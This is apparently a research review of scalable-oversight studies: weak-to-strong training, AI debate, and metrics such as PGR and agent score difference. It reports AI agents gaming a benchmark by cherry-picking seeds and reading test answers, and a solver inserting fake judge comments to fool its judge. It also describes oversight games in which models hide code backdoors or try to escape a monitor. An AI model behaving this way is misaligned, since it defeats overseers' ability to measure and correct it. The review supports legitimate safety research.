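The experiments covered three kinds of tasks. The first was a set of 22 language benchmarks on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to questions with two possible answers. The second was finding the best first move in a chess puzzle. The third was reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot responses people prefer. Developers use these predictions as the reward in RLHF.

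| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Most successful improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors; often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 at the largest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; above 0.4 for some small gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size helped, especially with larger students |
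| Reward modelling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Training first on the text of the responses, without the preferences, added 0.1 to 0.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the student for departing from the weak label. The confidence loss adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions of its own, even when they contradict the label. The added term worked best when the student was much larger than its supervisor, but with smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. No single method helped on all three families.

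These 2023 results are about models now far behind the frontier, but the differences between tasks are still instructive. Reward modelling, the task closest to how developers align chatbots, had the worst results. The 0.8 that people tend to remember comes from language benchmarks. On these, the largest models could often do nearly as well with five worked examples in a prompt as after fine-tuning, so much of the ability the weak labels had to elicit was already easy to elicit.

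There is also direct evidence that students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell as it learned the errors, even before one full pass through the training data. On the language benchmarks, stopping at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end. Finding that peak requires correct answers, which a real overseer would not have. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

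### One point can move PGR by a quarter

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 80%, the student 83% and the ceiling 84%. PGR is then 3/4, or 0.75. PGR would be 0.5 if the student scored 82% and 1 if the student scored 84%, so one point of noise in the student's score moves PGR by 0.25.

Noise of that size is normal, since a score of 83% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points. An error that large changes PGR by 0.3 in this example, but would change it by only 0.04 in the earlier example, where the gap was 30 points. Errors in the other two scores also affect PGR. If the supervisor's true score were 81%, the student's 83% would give a PGR of 0.67 instead of 0.75.

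A PGR is therefore hard to interpret without the three scores used to calculate it. A value of 0.75 might describe a student that beat its supervisor by 30 points or one that beat it by three, and the three-point gain might be mostly luck.

### How the setup differs from the real problem

Burns and colleagues list two main differences between their setup and people supervising a superhuman model. Both could make their results too optimistic.

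Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they learn from so much human writing. If people supply the labels, such a model could easily learn to predict what a person would say instead of what is true. This mistake was harder for the student models in weak-to-strong experiments to make, because they had not previously been trained to imitate small language models.

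The other problem is that the student's pretraining data probably contained questions much like those in the benchmarks, along with people's answers. A superhuman model might have worked out its most important knowledge for itself instead of learning it from text, and labels might be less able to bring that knowledge out. Burns and colleagues began to address this by taking a strong image model that had learned from pictures without labels and training it on labels produced by AlexNet, a much older image classifier. The student still did considerably better than AlexNet.

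"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" notes that weak models' errors may differ from human errors, and that its experiments measured a reward model's accuracy without using it to train a chatbot. Training would push a chatbot toward responses that the reward model overrates, so a reward model that does well on a fixed test could still fail in use.

A further worry is that the confidence loss encourages the student to favour its own predictions over the supervisor's labels. This is desirable when the student is more accurate and has good aims, but people supervise a powerful model partly because they are unsure of its aims. On a benchmark with an answer key, overruling the supervisor counts as success whenever the student is right, so we learn little from a high PGR about whether the supervisor could have corrected a student with bad aims.

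### When AI agents try to raise the score

AI agents produced the most striking later results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better training methods. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The student's main task was to predict which chatbot response people preferred, and the test data included sources absent from the training data.

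Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

Several of the agents' methods used the weak labels selectively. One kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal representation of the data, for instance because similar examples had the same label, and reached a PGR of 0.75. Another trained the student first on the labels the teacher was most confident about and then on all of them, and reached 0.68. A third used the student's predictions as well as the teacher's to estimate how likely each label was to be wrong, trained on the corrected labels, and reached 0.78.

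How well such methods transfer to other tasks is less clear. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best had 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's predictions before training, which were much poorer for code. They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise, although they suspect they had not drawn out the model's opinions well enough.

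The agents also found ways to raise PGR that had nothing to do with supervision. In the mathematics task, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so one agent ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. In the coding task, an agent ran the programs against tests and read off the answers. Wen and colleagues also found agents trying different random seeds and keeping the ones that scored well. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

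The agents could exploit the noise in PGR by picking seeds. They could submit as many predictions as they liked, see the score each time, and keep whichever version happened to do best. Human researchers can make the same mistake more slowly if they keep adjusting a method against one test set. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times, but they guarded against this mistake by setting aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end.

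The 0.97 is a strong result on a difficult version of the task, and the transfer to mathematics shows that the best method did more than memorise one dataset. But given the failure on Sonnet 4, the score does not mean that researchers are 97% of the way to supervising stronger models.

### Training debaters on a hidden text

Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes training both the debater and the judge. Reinforcement learning rewarded the winning argument and penalised the losing one by an amount that depended on how strongly the judge preferred the winner. Meanwhile, the judge learned to predict the correct answers from the arguments.

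The judge improved from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments did not improve, so the gain did not come from memorising answers or learning to guess.

The improvement probably came more from training the judge than from training the debaters. The debaters became more persuasive, but both figures average over debaters of different strengths, and Radhakrishnan found little evidence that stronger debaters helped the judge more. Training the judge also required known answers, so a real overseer would have to train it on questions that have them and hope that its skill carried over to harder ones. Radhakrishnan proposed testing this as a next step.

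*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, separated the two effects by freezing the judge. They first fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on earlier human verdicts, which made its confidence more realistic and reduced its tendency to agree with whoever was speaking. They then trained only the debater, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

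At each turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers continued the debate from both and recorded how confident the judge finally was in that side, r₀ after one speech and r₁ after the other. They then trained the debater to prefer the first speech with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₀ − r₁))).

If the judge ended up 80% confident after one speech and 60% confident after the other, the target would be about 0.80. The debater therefore learned more from a speech that made a large difference than from one that made little. This reward did not depend on the correct answer.

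In debates between copies of the same model, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the version that had only learned from example transcripts. The fully trained debater also quoted almost twice as much of the story. Training a consultant the same way made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. The consultant became repetitive, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

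Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with three forms of consultancy, which show where its advantage comes from:

| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, assigned a side at random | 68% |
| A consultant for each side, judged separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each side, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing a case for both answers adds 4 points, and being able to compare the cases directly adds another 3. Only the last 2 points come from the features specific to debate, where each side trains against an opponent and can reply to it. A researcher who ran only the first and last conditions would find a 9-point advantage and might credit all of it to the two sides arguing against each other.

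Those figures average over models from different stages of training. The debaters helped the judge more as they grew stronger, but the trained consultants did not, so the gap might widen with further training. However, the judge in this experiment was a much more capable model than the debaters, whose only advantage was that they could read the story.

### Training against a weaker judge

The 2026 mathematics experiment is the closest of these studies to the original proposal, because it trained a strong model against a weaker judge and hid only the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues asked a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for eight verdicts on each solution. If the judge accepted a solution six times out of eight, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25. For comparison, they trained a solver against the same judge with no critic.

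Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It began to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as before, and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. This is the most useful result in the paper, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

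The solver's peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%). The ceiling, set by a model rewarded according to the correct answers, was 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues report a PGR of 45%, but they use the solver trained without a critic as the floor, whereas Burns and colleagues used the weak supervisor's own score. The judge could solve 66.7% of these problems itself, and with that as the floor, PGR would be 76% with a critic and 56% without one. The reported 45% is therefore not directly comparable with PGRs from weak-to-strong studies.

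PGR is also unstable here because the floor and ceiling are only 4.7 points apart, so an error of one point in the debate score would move it by about 0.21. The ceiling comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the peak was higher with debate, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

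The critic did not always debate honestly. In preliminary runs with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that a trained debater will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They report the same problem in a concurrent project by another team, where the solvers became more accurate but the critics learned to win with spurious objections.

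Another of their experiments is more worrying for the theory. They froze the solver and rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. Training progressed slowly, even though a separate run showed that the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. That ability was evidently not enough to persuade this judge. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change.

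In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on a different form of debate, between a "prover" and an "estimator", which theorists designed to stop debaters from winning with arguments too tangled to evaluate. The tasks had long texts and checkable answers. Guan and Hou carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still encountered a problem, which they describe as misaligned incentives.

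### Can researchers imitate training more cheaply?

Reinforcement learning is expensive, and a bad result may only mean that the settings were wrong. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results, and the researchers calculated what would happen if each side picked the most successful of several attempts. This imitates the pressure of training without changing the model, but it is also expensive, at roughly $500 per question.

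On programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. A rebuttal helped further on programming and visual puzzles but made results worse on formal proofs. These results agree with Kenton and colleagues on the main point, that a critic can protect a judge from a solver optimized for the judge's approval.

The two studies reached different conclusions about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that choosing the most persuasive critiques made essentially no difference, so an ordinary prompted critic was enough. Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic was no better than having no critic, and concluded that the solver and critic have to train together.

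Both could be right about their own setting. A solver that trains for thousands of steps can find a trick that works against a frozen critic and use it on every question, whereas picking the best of ten attempts can only select tricks the model happened to try. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit, and its main experiment used only 28 questions. Best-of-ten selection looks useful for ruling out bad forms of debate, but it can't yet show that a promising form will still work when the solver is trained.

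### Adding debate to weak-to-strong training

A few researchers have combined debate with weak-to-strong training. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two models debate whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct, with one arguing for it and one against. After several rounds, the weak teacher reads their final explanations and labels the answer, and the strong student trains on those labels. The debate is meant to improve the labels.

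According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) instead fine-tuned the weak supervisor on material that the strong debaters had produced. This could make the supervisor more capable, but it also lets the strong models influence the model that is supposed to check them. Kenton and colleagues kept their own judge frozen and treated it as trusted.

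These combinations make PGR harder to interpret, because debate can raise the floor as well as the student's score. In the earlier example, the supervisor scored 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. Suppose debate raises the supervisor to 72% and the student to 80%. PGR falls from 0.5 to 0.44 if the improved supervisor is the floor, even though the student improved, but rises to 0.67 if the original supervisor remains the floor.

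### One hypothesis or two?

Debate studies test whether arguments help a weak judge make fewer mistakes, while weak-to-strong studies test whether a strong model can learn the right lesson from supervision that still contains mistakes. Either hypothesis could be true without the other, and Burns and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary.

The student's success depends on which mistakes the supervisor makes as well as how many. In early experiments, Burns and colleagues found that students generalised better when the supervisor's errors were hard to imitate. For example, a judge might be wrong about 20% of solutions, with no pattern to its errors. A student trained on its judgments has little to copy and may learn the task anyway. If another judge is wrong about only 10%, but always because a solution sounds confident, its student can easily learn to sound confident.

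Persuasion tends to produce the second kind of error. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, the solver's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific. So debate could raise a judge's accuracy and still produce a worse student if the remaining errors are the ones a persuasive model can cause at will.

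A good result from a prompted debate therefore can't substitute for a training run. The 2026 mathematics experiment comes closest to testing both hypotheses together. Without a critic, the solver reached 72.6% under a judge that could solve only 66.7% of the problems, and adding the critic raised the solver's score by 2.1 points. The first gain can't simply be credited to generalisation and the second to debate, because the judge was checking solutions, which can be easier than finding them. Its verdicts may have been more accurate than its own answers, in which case the solver had fewer errors to overcome than the 66.7% suggests.

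## Can results from different studies be put on one scale?

Adding a critic to the 2026 mathematics experiment raised the solver's accuracy by 2.1 points. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by up to 15.7 points, and in the QuALITY debates run by Khan and colleagues, people scored about 28 points higher than they did unaided. The first gain is in a trained solver's accuracy and the other two are in the scores of judges doing different tasks, so the larger gain on QuALITY doesn't show that debate works better on science fiction than on mathematics.

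Researchers could get around this by agreeing on a better measure or by converting existing results to a common scale. Both approaches are worth trying, but neither yet makes it possible to rank results across studies.

### What each measure rewards

| Measure | What raises it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | Picking the right answer, however narrowly | The judge's confidence, and whether it tends to accept errors or reject truths |
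| Probability scores | High confidence when right, low confidence when wrong | Whether a bad score comes from many mistakes or a few overconfident ones |
| Elo rating | Persuading the judge | Whether the persuasive side was right |
| Macro-F1 | Recognising both correct and incorrect solutions | Which of the two the judge got better at |
| Performance gap recovered (PGR) | Getting closer to the ceiling | How far the ceiling was from the floor |
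| Agent score difference (ASD) | Rewarding the expert more for the truth than for a falsehood | How often the judge ends up with the right answer |

Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to understand, but it doesn't reflect the judge's confidence, which an overseer could use. A judge who is 51% sure of the right answer scores the same as one who is 99% sure. When Khan and colleagues excluded debate verdicts that human judges gave with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94% instead of 88%.

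Probability scores take a judge's confidence into account, but different scores can rank the same judges differently. Suppose two judges are both right 80% of the time, but the first always reports 80% confidence and the second always reports 99%. A third judge always reports 50%. The Brier score averages the squared distance between the judge's probability and the truth, so lower is better. The three judges get 0.16, 0.20 and 0.25, which puts the overconfident second judge ahead of the third. The log score averages ln p, where p is the probability the judge gave the correct answer, so higher is better. On this score the judges get −0.50, −0.93 and −0.69, which puts the third judge ahead of the second.

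Two teams could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same verdicts. Khan and colleagues reduced this problem by only letting people report confidence between 5% and 95%. With confidence capped at 95%, the overconfident judge's log score would be −0.64, slightly better than that of the judge who always answers 50%. They also found that people were underconfident when judging debates and that models were overconfident. A log score would penalize the models' mistakes especially heavily.

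Elo ratings mean little outside the group of debaters and the judge that produced them. Kenton and colleagues noticed that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and wondered whether judges favour arguments from their own family of models. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* (2024) reports similar signs with four judges and seven debaters. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last, but neither Llama judge did. Khan and colleagues also saw some rankings change with the judge, but found no clear favouritism.

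Macro-F1 still depends on how many solutions are wrong. The judge in the earlier example, who accepted 90% of correct solutions and rejected half of the incorrect ones, scored 0.71 when 30% of the solutions were wrong. With 5% wrong, the same judge would score 0.61, so a better solver would lower the judge's score.

The average also doesn't show where the improvement came from. In the three pairings where debate helped in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, F1 rose by 21 to 25 points for incorrect solutions and by only 4 to 7 for correct ones. Even these separate scores don't show how each judge's verdicts changed. Claude Opus 4.5 had been too reluctant to accept correct solutions, so its largest change was to accept more of them, while the other two judges mainly rejected more incorrect ones.

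### Does the truth pay?

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong target for training honest experts. Training pushes an expert towards whatever earns the most reward, so the target should be a higher reward for telling the truth than for lying.

To measure this, let the expert's reward be the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the answer the expert argues for. Call that probability p(true) in the run where the expert argues for the truth, and p(false) in the run where it argues for the falsehood. The agent score difference is the reward for the truth minus the reward for the lie:

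ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

The expert scores higher by telling the truth if ASD is positive and by lying if it is negative. If ASD is zero, the expert has no reason to prefer either answer.

The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. A gullible judge might give 0.9 to whatever it has just heard. Simultaneous debate between identical debaters is an exception. Both sides speak at once and someone always defends each answer, so it makes no difference to the transcript which debater we call "the expert". The judge reads the same debate in both runs and has a single belief p in the true answer. Then p(false) is 1 − p, and

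ASD = log p − log(1 − p),

which rises whenever p rises. On any one question, ASD in simultaneous debate is therefore just another way of scoring the judge. In consultancy, the judge has a different conversation in each run, and its accuracy also depends on how often the expert argues for the truth.

Suppose the judge gives an honest consultant's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying consultant's answer 0.6, as in the example about Syme. Both are above one half, so the judge always sides with the consultant. If researchers assign the answers at random, the judge is right 50% of the time. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time, so is the judge. Yet ASD is about 0.29 in both cases, because the judge's two probabilities are the same.

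A judge who blindly trusts this consultant, giving its answer a probability of 1 whatever it is, would also be 90% accurate and would have an ASD of ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. The 90% figure is realistic, because when Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on a sample of school mathematics questions, it argued for the right answer more than 90% of the time.

This is an advantage over accuracy, and it removes the need to guess how often a future expert would lie. But the average ASD can be positive even when lying earns a higher reward than telling the truth on some questions. If ASD is 1.0 on one question and −0.5 on another, the average is 0.25, but an expert that maximizes its reward will still lie on the second question. The team suggests that later work look at the worst cases as well as the average, since one rare failure could be catastrophic.

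ASD does not put different datasets on one scale either. An unaided judge ignores the expert, so its ASD is the log-odds it already gave the right answer. ASD is therefore high on easy questions before any oversight begins. Researchers can compare ASDs for several oversight methods on the same questions with the same judge, but the difference between a score of 1.2 on school mathematics and 0.8 on QuALITY might only reflect how much each judge knew beforehand.

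Published accuracies can't be converted to ASD because they don't include how strongly the judge believed each side. The raw data could sometimes be converted. For example, Khan and colleagues tested consultants on both correct and incorrect answers and recorded the judges' confidence, which is most of the data required for the calculation.

### A test with a calculator

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues released a Python library, SOlib, to make such comparisons easier. A researcher writes an oversight method as a short program and supplies an expert, a judge and some questions with known answers. The library then has the expert argue for each answer and calculates the rewards.

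The team demonstrated it on 100 school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset, with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. The experts were two Claude 3.5 models, each tested with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The judge never had a calculator, so the experts with one had better tools as well as greater ability.

The reported results use Brier scores instead of logarithms because the logarithm of a probability can fall to minus infinity. In the paper's Brier version, ASD simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), so it ranges from −2 to 2.

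| Oversight method | What the judge goes by | ASD |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | The question alone | 1.24 |
| "Propaganda", a stand-in for RLHF | One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | A conversation with one expert | 0.28–0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | Arguments for both answers | 1.37–1.42 |

Debate scored highest, but its lead over the unaided judge is easier to interpret as a probability. If p is the probability the judge assigns to the right answer, then in simultaneous debate p(false) is 1 − p, so ASD is 4p − 2. The two simultaneous versions scored 1.38 and 1.42, so the judge put an average of 85% and 86% on the right answer. The same conversion gives 81% for the unaided judge. A gain of four or five points is respectable on questions this easy, but 100 questions and one judge are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

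Consultancy's very poor score is more surprising, since it differs from propaganda mainly in that the judge can ask questions. The team suspects that conversation lets the expert manipulate the judge. But the two kinds of expert also had different instructions. The consultant's prompt told it that the truth of its answer and arguments did not matter and that its only goal was to convince the judge. The propaganda prompt asked for the best possible case and told the expert to expect an opponent. Some of the difference in scores may come from the wording, so it would be worth running both methods with the same prompt.

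The team also reports that more capable debaters had a higher ASD, in line with Khan and colleagues' finding about persuasion. The team measured capability by an expert's expected reward, assuming that the expert argues more often for whichever answer brings a higher reward. The result is weaker support than it sounds because, in simultaneous debate, expected reward and ASD are both calculated from the judge's belief in the true answer. When the judge is mostly right, anything that makes it more confident will tend to raise both.

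The experiment was a limited test of the tool gap because of its wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them and was told to make mistakes of understanding instead of arithmetic, because the debaters would have calculators. That makes the wrong answers more plausible, but a calculator is little help in exposing a misread question. The average scores also combine experts with and without the calculator, so they don't show whether it helped.

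An earlier experiment from the same project, *Inference only debate experiments using math problems*, also used 100 GSM8K questions but measured accuracy. Debate did not consistently beat the unaided judge, and more persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate. The different measures could explain part of the contrast, since a debate that raises a judge's confidence in the right answer from 60% to 90% improves ASD without changing accuracy. But the judges, most of the debaters and the number of rounds also differed between the two experiments.

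The most serious limit applies to every use of ASD. Measuring it requires an expert that argues for the false answer as skilfully as a deceptive model would, but researchers use a model that has been instructed to argue for it. If that model lies badly, p(false) will be too low and the oversight method will look safer than it is. In the example above, a more skilled liar who raised p(false) from 0.6 to 0.85 would change ASD from 0.29 to −0.06, which means the expert would score higher by lying than by telling the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that all their results depend on current models imitating misaligned behaviour reasonably well, and that the same is true of earlier debate experiments.

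### Rescaling the QuALITY results

An advantage of converting old results is that it requires no new experiments. One way could be to adapt PGR, the share of the gap between a weak teacher and a strong ceiling that a student covers. The unaided judge's performance would be the floor, the performance of a judge who has read the whole story would be the ceiling, and the result would be the share of that gap that debate covers.

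Khan and colleagues made this calculation for model judges on 400 questions and got about 60%. The figures in this table are new arithmetic, based on the main accuracies in their paper:

| Judges | Unaided | With debate | Ceiling | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 75.6% | 92.5% | 0.62 |
| People, lower ceiling | 60% | 88% | 89% | 0.97 |
| People, higher ceiling | 60% | 88% | 100% | 0.70 |

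Debate added about 28 points for both kinds of judge, but human judges had less room to improve, so the same gain closed a larger share of their gap to the ceiling. How much larger depends on the accuracy of people who have read the stories, which Khan and colleagues did not measure. They took the figure of 89% from QuALITY and called it a lower bound, because they had kept only questions that every unhurried reader answered correctly.

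The 89% ceiling is probably too low. When Khan and colleagues pooled several people's verdicts on each debate, accuracy reached at least 95%, so the share of the gap closed would be 1.2 if 89% were the ceiling. The share for individual judges is therefore probably closer to 0.70 than 0.97. The floor is also uncertain, because the unaided people answered a different set of questions. If they would have scored 50% on the main set, the range would be 0.76 to 0.97.

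Debate's lead over consultancy still differs between people and models after rescaling. As a share of the gap, it is 0.49 with models and between 0.25 and 0.34 with people.

Kenton and colleagues could calculate a ceiling for the tasks with a hidden article by giving the judge the article. This method doesn't work for mathematics or logic tasks, where the judge can already see everything. The ceiling for those tasks could be a perfect score or the debater's own accuracy, which averaged 84% on the study's text tasks with nothing hidden.

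Suppose a judge scores 75% alone and 78% with debate on such a task. Debate closes 0.12 of the gap to a perfect score and 0.33 of the gap to the debater's 84%. If the judge instead scores 82% alone and 85% with debate, the same three-point gain is 0.17 of the gap to a perfect score and 1.5 times the gap to the debater's score. The debater's accuracy isn't an upper limit, because a good debate might reveal an answer the debater would have missed on its own. And when a model judges copies of itself, as Gemini Pro 1.5 did, the gap between judge and debater is zero, so the calculation is meaningless.

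The choice of ceiling can also make an experiment look more successful than it is. If the ceiling were the critic's own macro-F1, debate would appear to close nearly the whole gap in the three successful pairings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, even if the critic made many mistakes.

Even where a ceiling exists, closing the same share of the gap need not mean equal success, because the gap represents different things in different studies. A debate that closes 0.62 of the gap on QuALITY has given the judge most of the missing evidence, whereas a student that closes 0.62 of the gap in a weak-to-strong study has shown most of an ability that it may have had before training.

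### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) try a more ambitious common scale in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to escape it. Each model gets separate Elo ratings for how well it plays the two roles. As in chess, the difference between the two players' ratings gives the Guard's chance of winning.

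The researchers then plot the ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses. They expect the line to be flat while a model is too weak to play, rise as the model improves, and flatten again once it plays as well as anyone can. They use these lines to predict how a Guard would fare against a much stronger Houdini.

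They apply this to four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer through discussion and votes.
- In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects the program.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

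The final success rates describe a chain of oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the target. Every link has to hold, so two links that each succeed 70% of the time give a 49% chance overall. With the best number of links for each game, and a target 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimates are:

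| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is almost four times that of any other game, but a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates. Engels and colleagues point out that random players almost never win the other games. Debate's rate is only about 3% of the way from chance to certainty.

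What counts as a win also varies. In Backdoor Code, stronger models had higher Houdini ratings only because they were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to detect. In Wargames, the narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decides whether the AI has escaped, so the ratings partly reflect that model's judgments of what is plausible in a story.

The percentages also rest on large assumptions. The models that Engels and colleagues tested ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 on Chatbot Arena, a spread of 274 points, so they observed no gap as large as 400. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue straight and that each link in the chain succeeds or fails independently. They also assume that Chatbot Arena ratings measure general ability, though the ratings may partly measure how pleasant people find a model's style. As with ASD, a prompt told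 the deceptive models to deceive.

The slopes are probably more useful than the percentages because they show which side gains more as models improve. In Debate, stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, the attackers' ratings rose much faster than the inspectors'. But even these trends depend on the questions. The main debate result comes from 20 questions in TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, and on BoolQ the judges barely improved with general ability.

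## Does the lack of a shared protocol keep results from accumulating?

Results can accumulate without a common scale if the same pattern keeps turning up in different experiments. If debate added 10 points in one study and 3 in another, we would still learn something from the fact that it helped in both. By this looser standard, some findings have held up fairly well:

| Finding | Did it recur? | Where it held | Where it weakened or failed |
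|---|---|---|---|
| Debate beats assigned consultancy | Yes | Human and model judges; hidden and visible material; prompted and trained debaters | GPT-4 debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues; Claude Sonnet 4 as judge in 2026 |
| Extra rounds add little | Yes, in short debates | Stories, school mathematics, code and puzzles | A rebuttal helped a handicapped judge in the 2026 mathematics training |
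| Judges often accept a lone expert's own answer when it is wrong | Yes | Fact-checking, exam-style questions and open consultancy | People who checked quotations in the 2022 sandwiching study did better |
| A student outperforms its weak teacher | Yes, by very different amounts | Language, images and chatbot preferences | Chess puzzles with the weakest teachers; one method on code |
| Stronger debaters make judges more accurate | Partly | Mostly debates about hidden texts | Little or no clear effect in several other experiments |
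| Debate beats the unaided judge | Split | Hidden texts; people judging obscure discoveries | Most visible tasks with model judges |
| Debate beats open consultancy | Split | Three of five pairings on code and puzzles | Most other tests with model judges |

The first two findings are the most secure results about debate, but they are less informative than they look. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call debate's win over assigned consultancy a "sufficing" result because assigned consultancy is a weak baseline. Such a result doesn't help in choosing the best of several oversight methods.

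The finding about rounds has a different weakness. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also saw no significant effect from the number of turns, and they note that earlier debate experiments had consistently found the same. But they point out that the 2018 theory predicts a benefit from longer debates only on harder problems, and they used school mathematics questions. A single good argument can also be enough on other tasks, since a short quotation can settle most questions about a story and one counterexample can show that a program is wrong. If nearly every experiment uses questions like these, repeating the test will keep showing no benefit from extra rounds, even if they help on harder problems.

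So a finding that survives a change of model or dataset may still depend on something that nobody changed.

### The case that variety is the obstacle

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal don't try to fully reconcile the gains that Khan and colleagues found with the weak or null effects that Kenton and colleagues found. They write that direct comparison is difficult because the oversight method, task and judge all differ.

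Their explanation of when debate helps is an example of the problem. They think debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and they can check this because their critic says whether it agrees with each solution. In most earlier studies, the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, so the debater never gave a verdict that could be compared with the judge's. Kenton and colleagues did record how their debater would have answered on its own, so their data might allow a rough version of this check. For most of the other studies, someone would have to go back and ask the models for their own answers.

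Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues complain more broadly that the earlier debate experiments don't generalise to other oversight methods. Different methods give the judge different amounts of information and reasoning, and it isn't obvious how to adjust for this. Assigned consultancy gives the judge quotations, as debate does, but some methods have no consultant, such as self-critique, in which a model points out the flaws in its own answer. A 10-point lead for debate over assigned consultancy doesn't show whether debate would beat self-critique.

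Using different designs also wastes data, which matters most for experiments with people, which are expensive and usually small. Suppose that debate raises accuracy from 74% to 80%, and that four teams each collect 100 judgments with debate and 100 without. The standard error of each team's difference is about 5.9 points, so most of the teams will report no significant difference. If all four used the same design, somebody could pool their data and reduce the standard error to about 3.0 points, which is just small enough to detect the gain. If they used four different designs, pooling would average four different effects, and a null result could mean that debate helped in two of the designs and hurt in the other two.

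### The standard that debate researchers inherited

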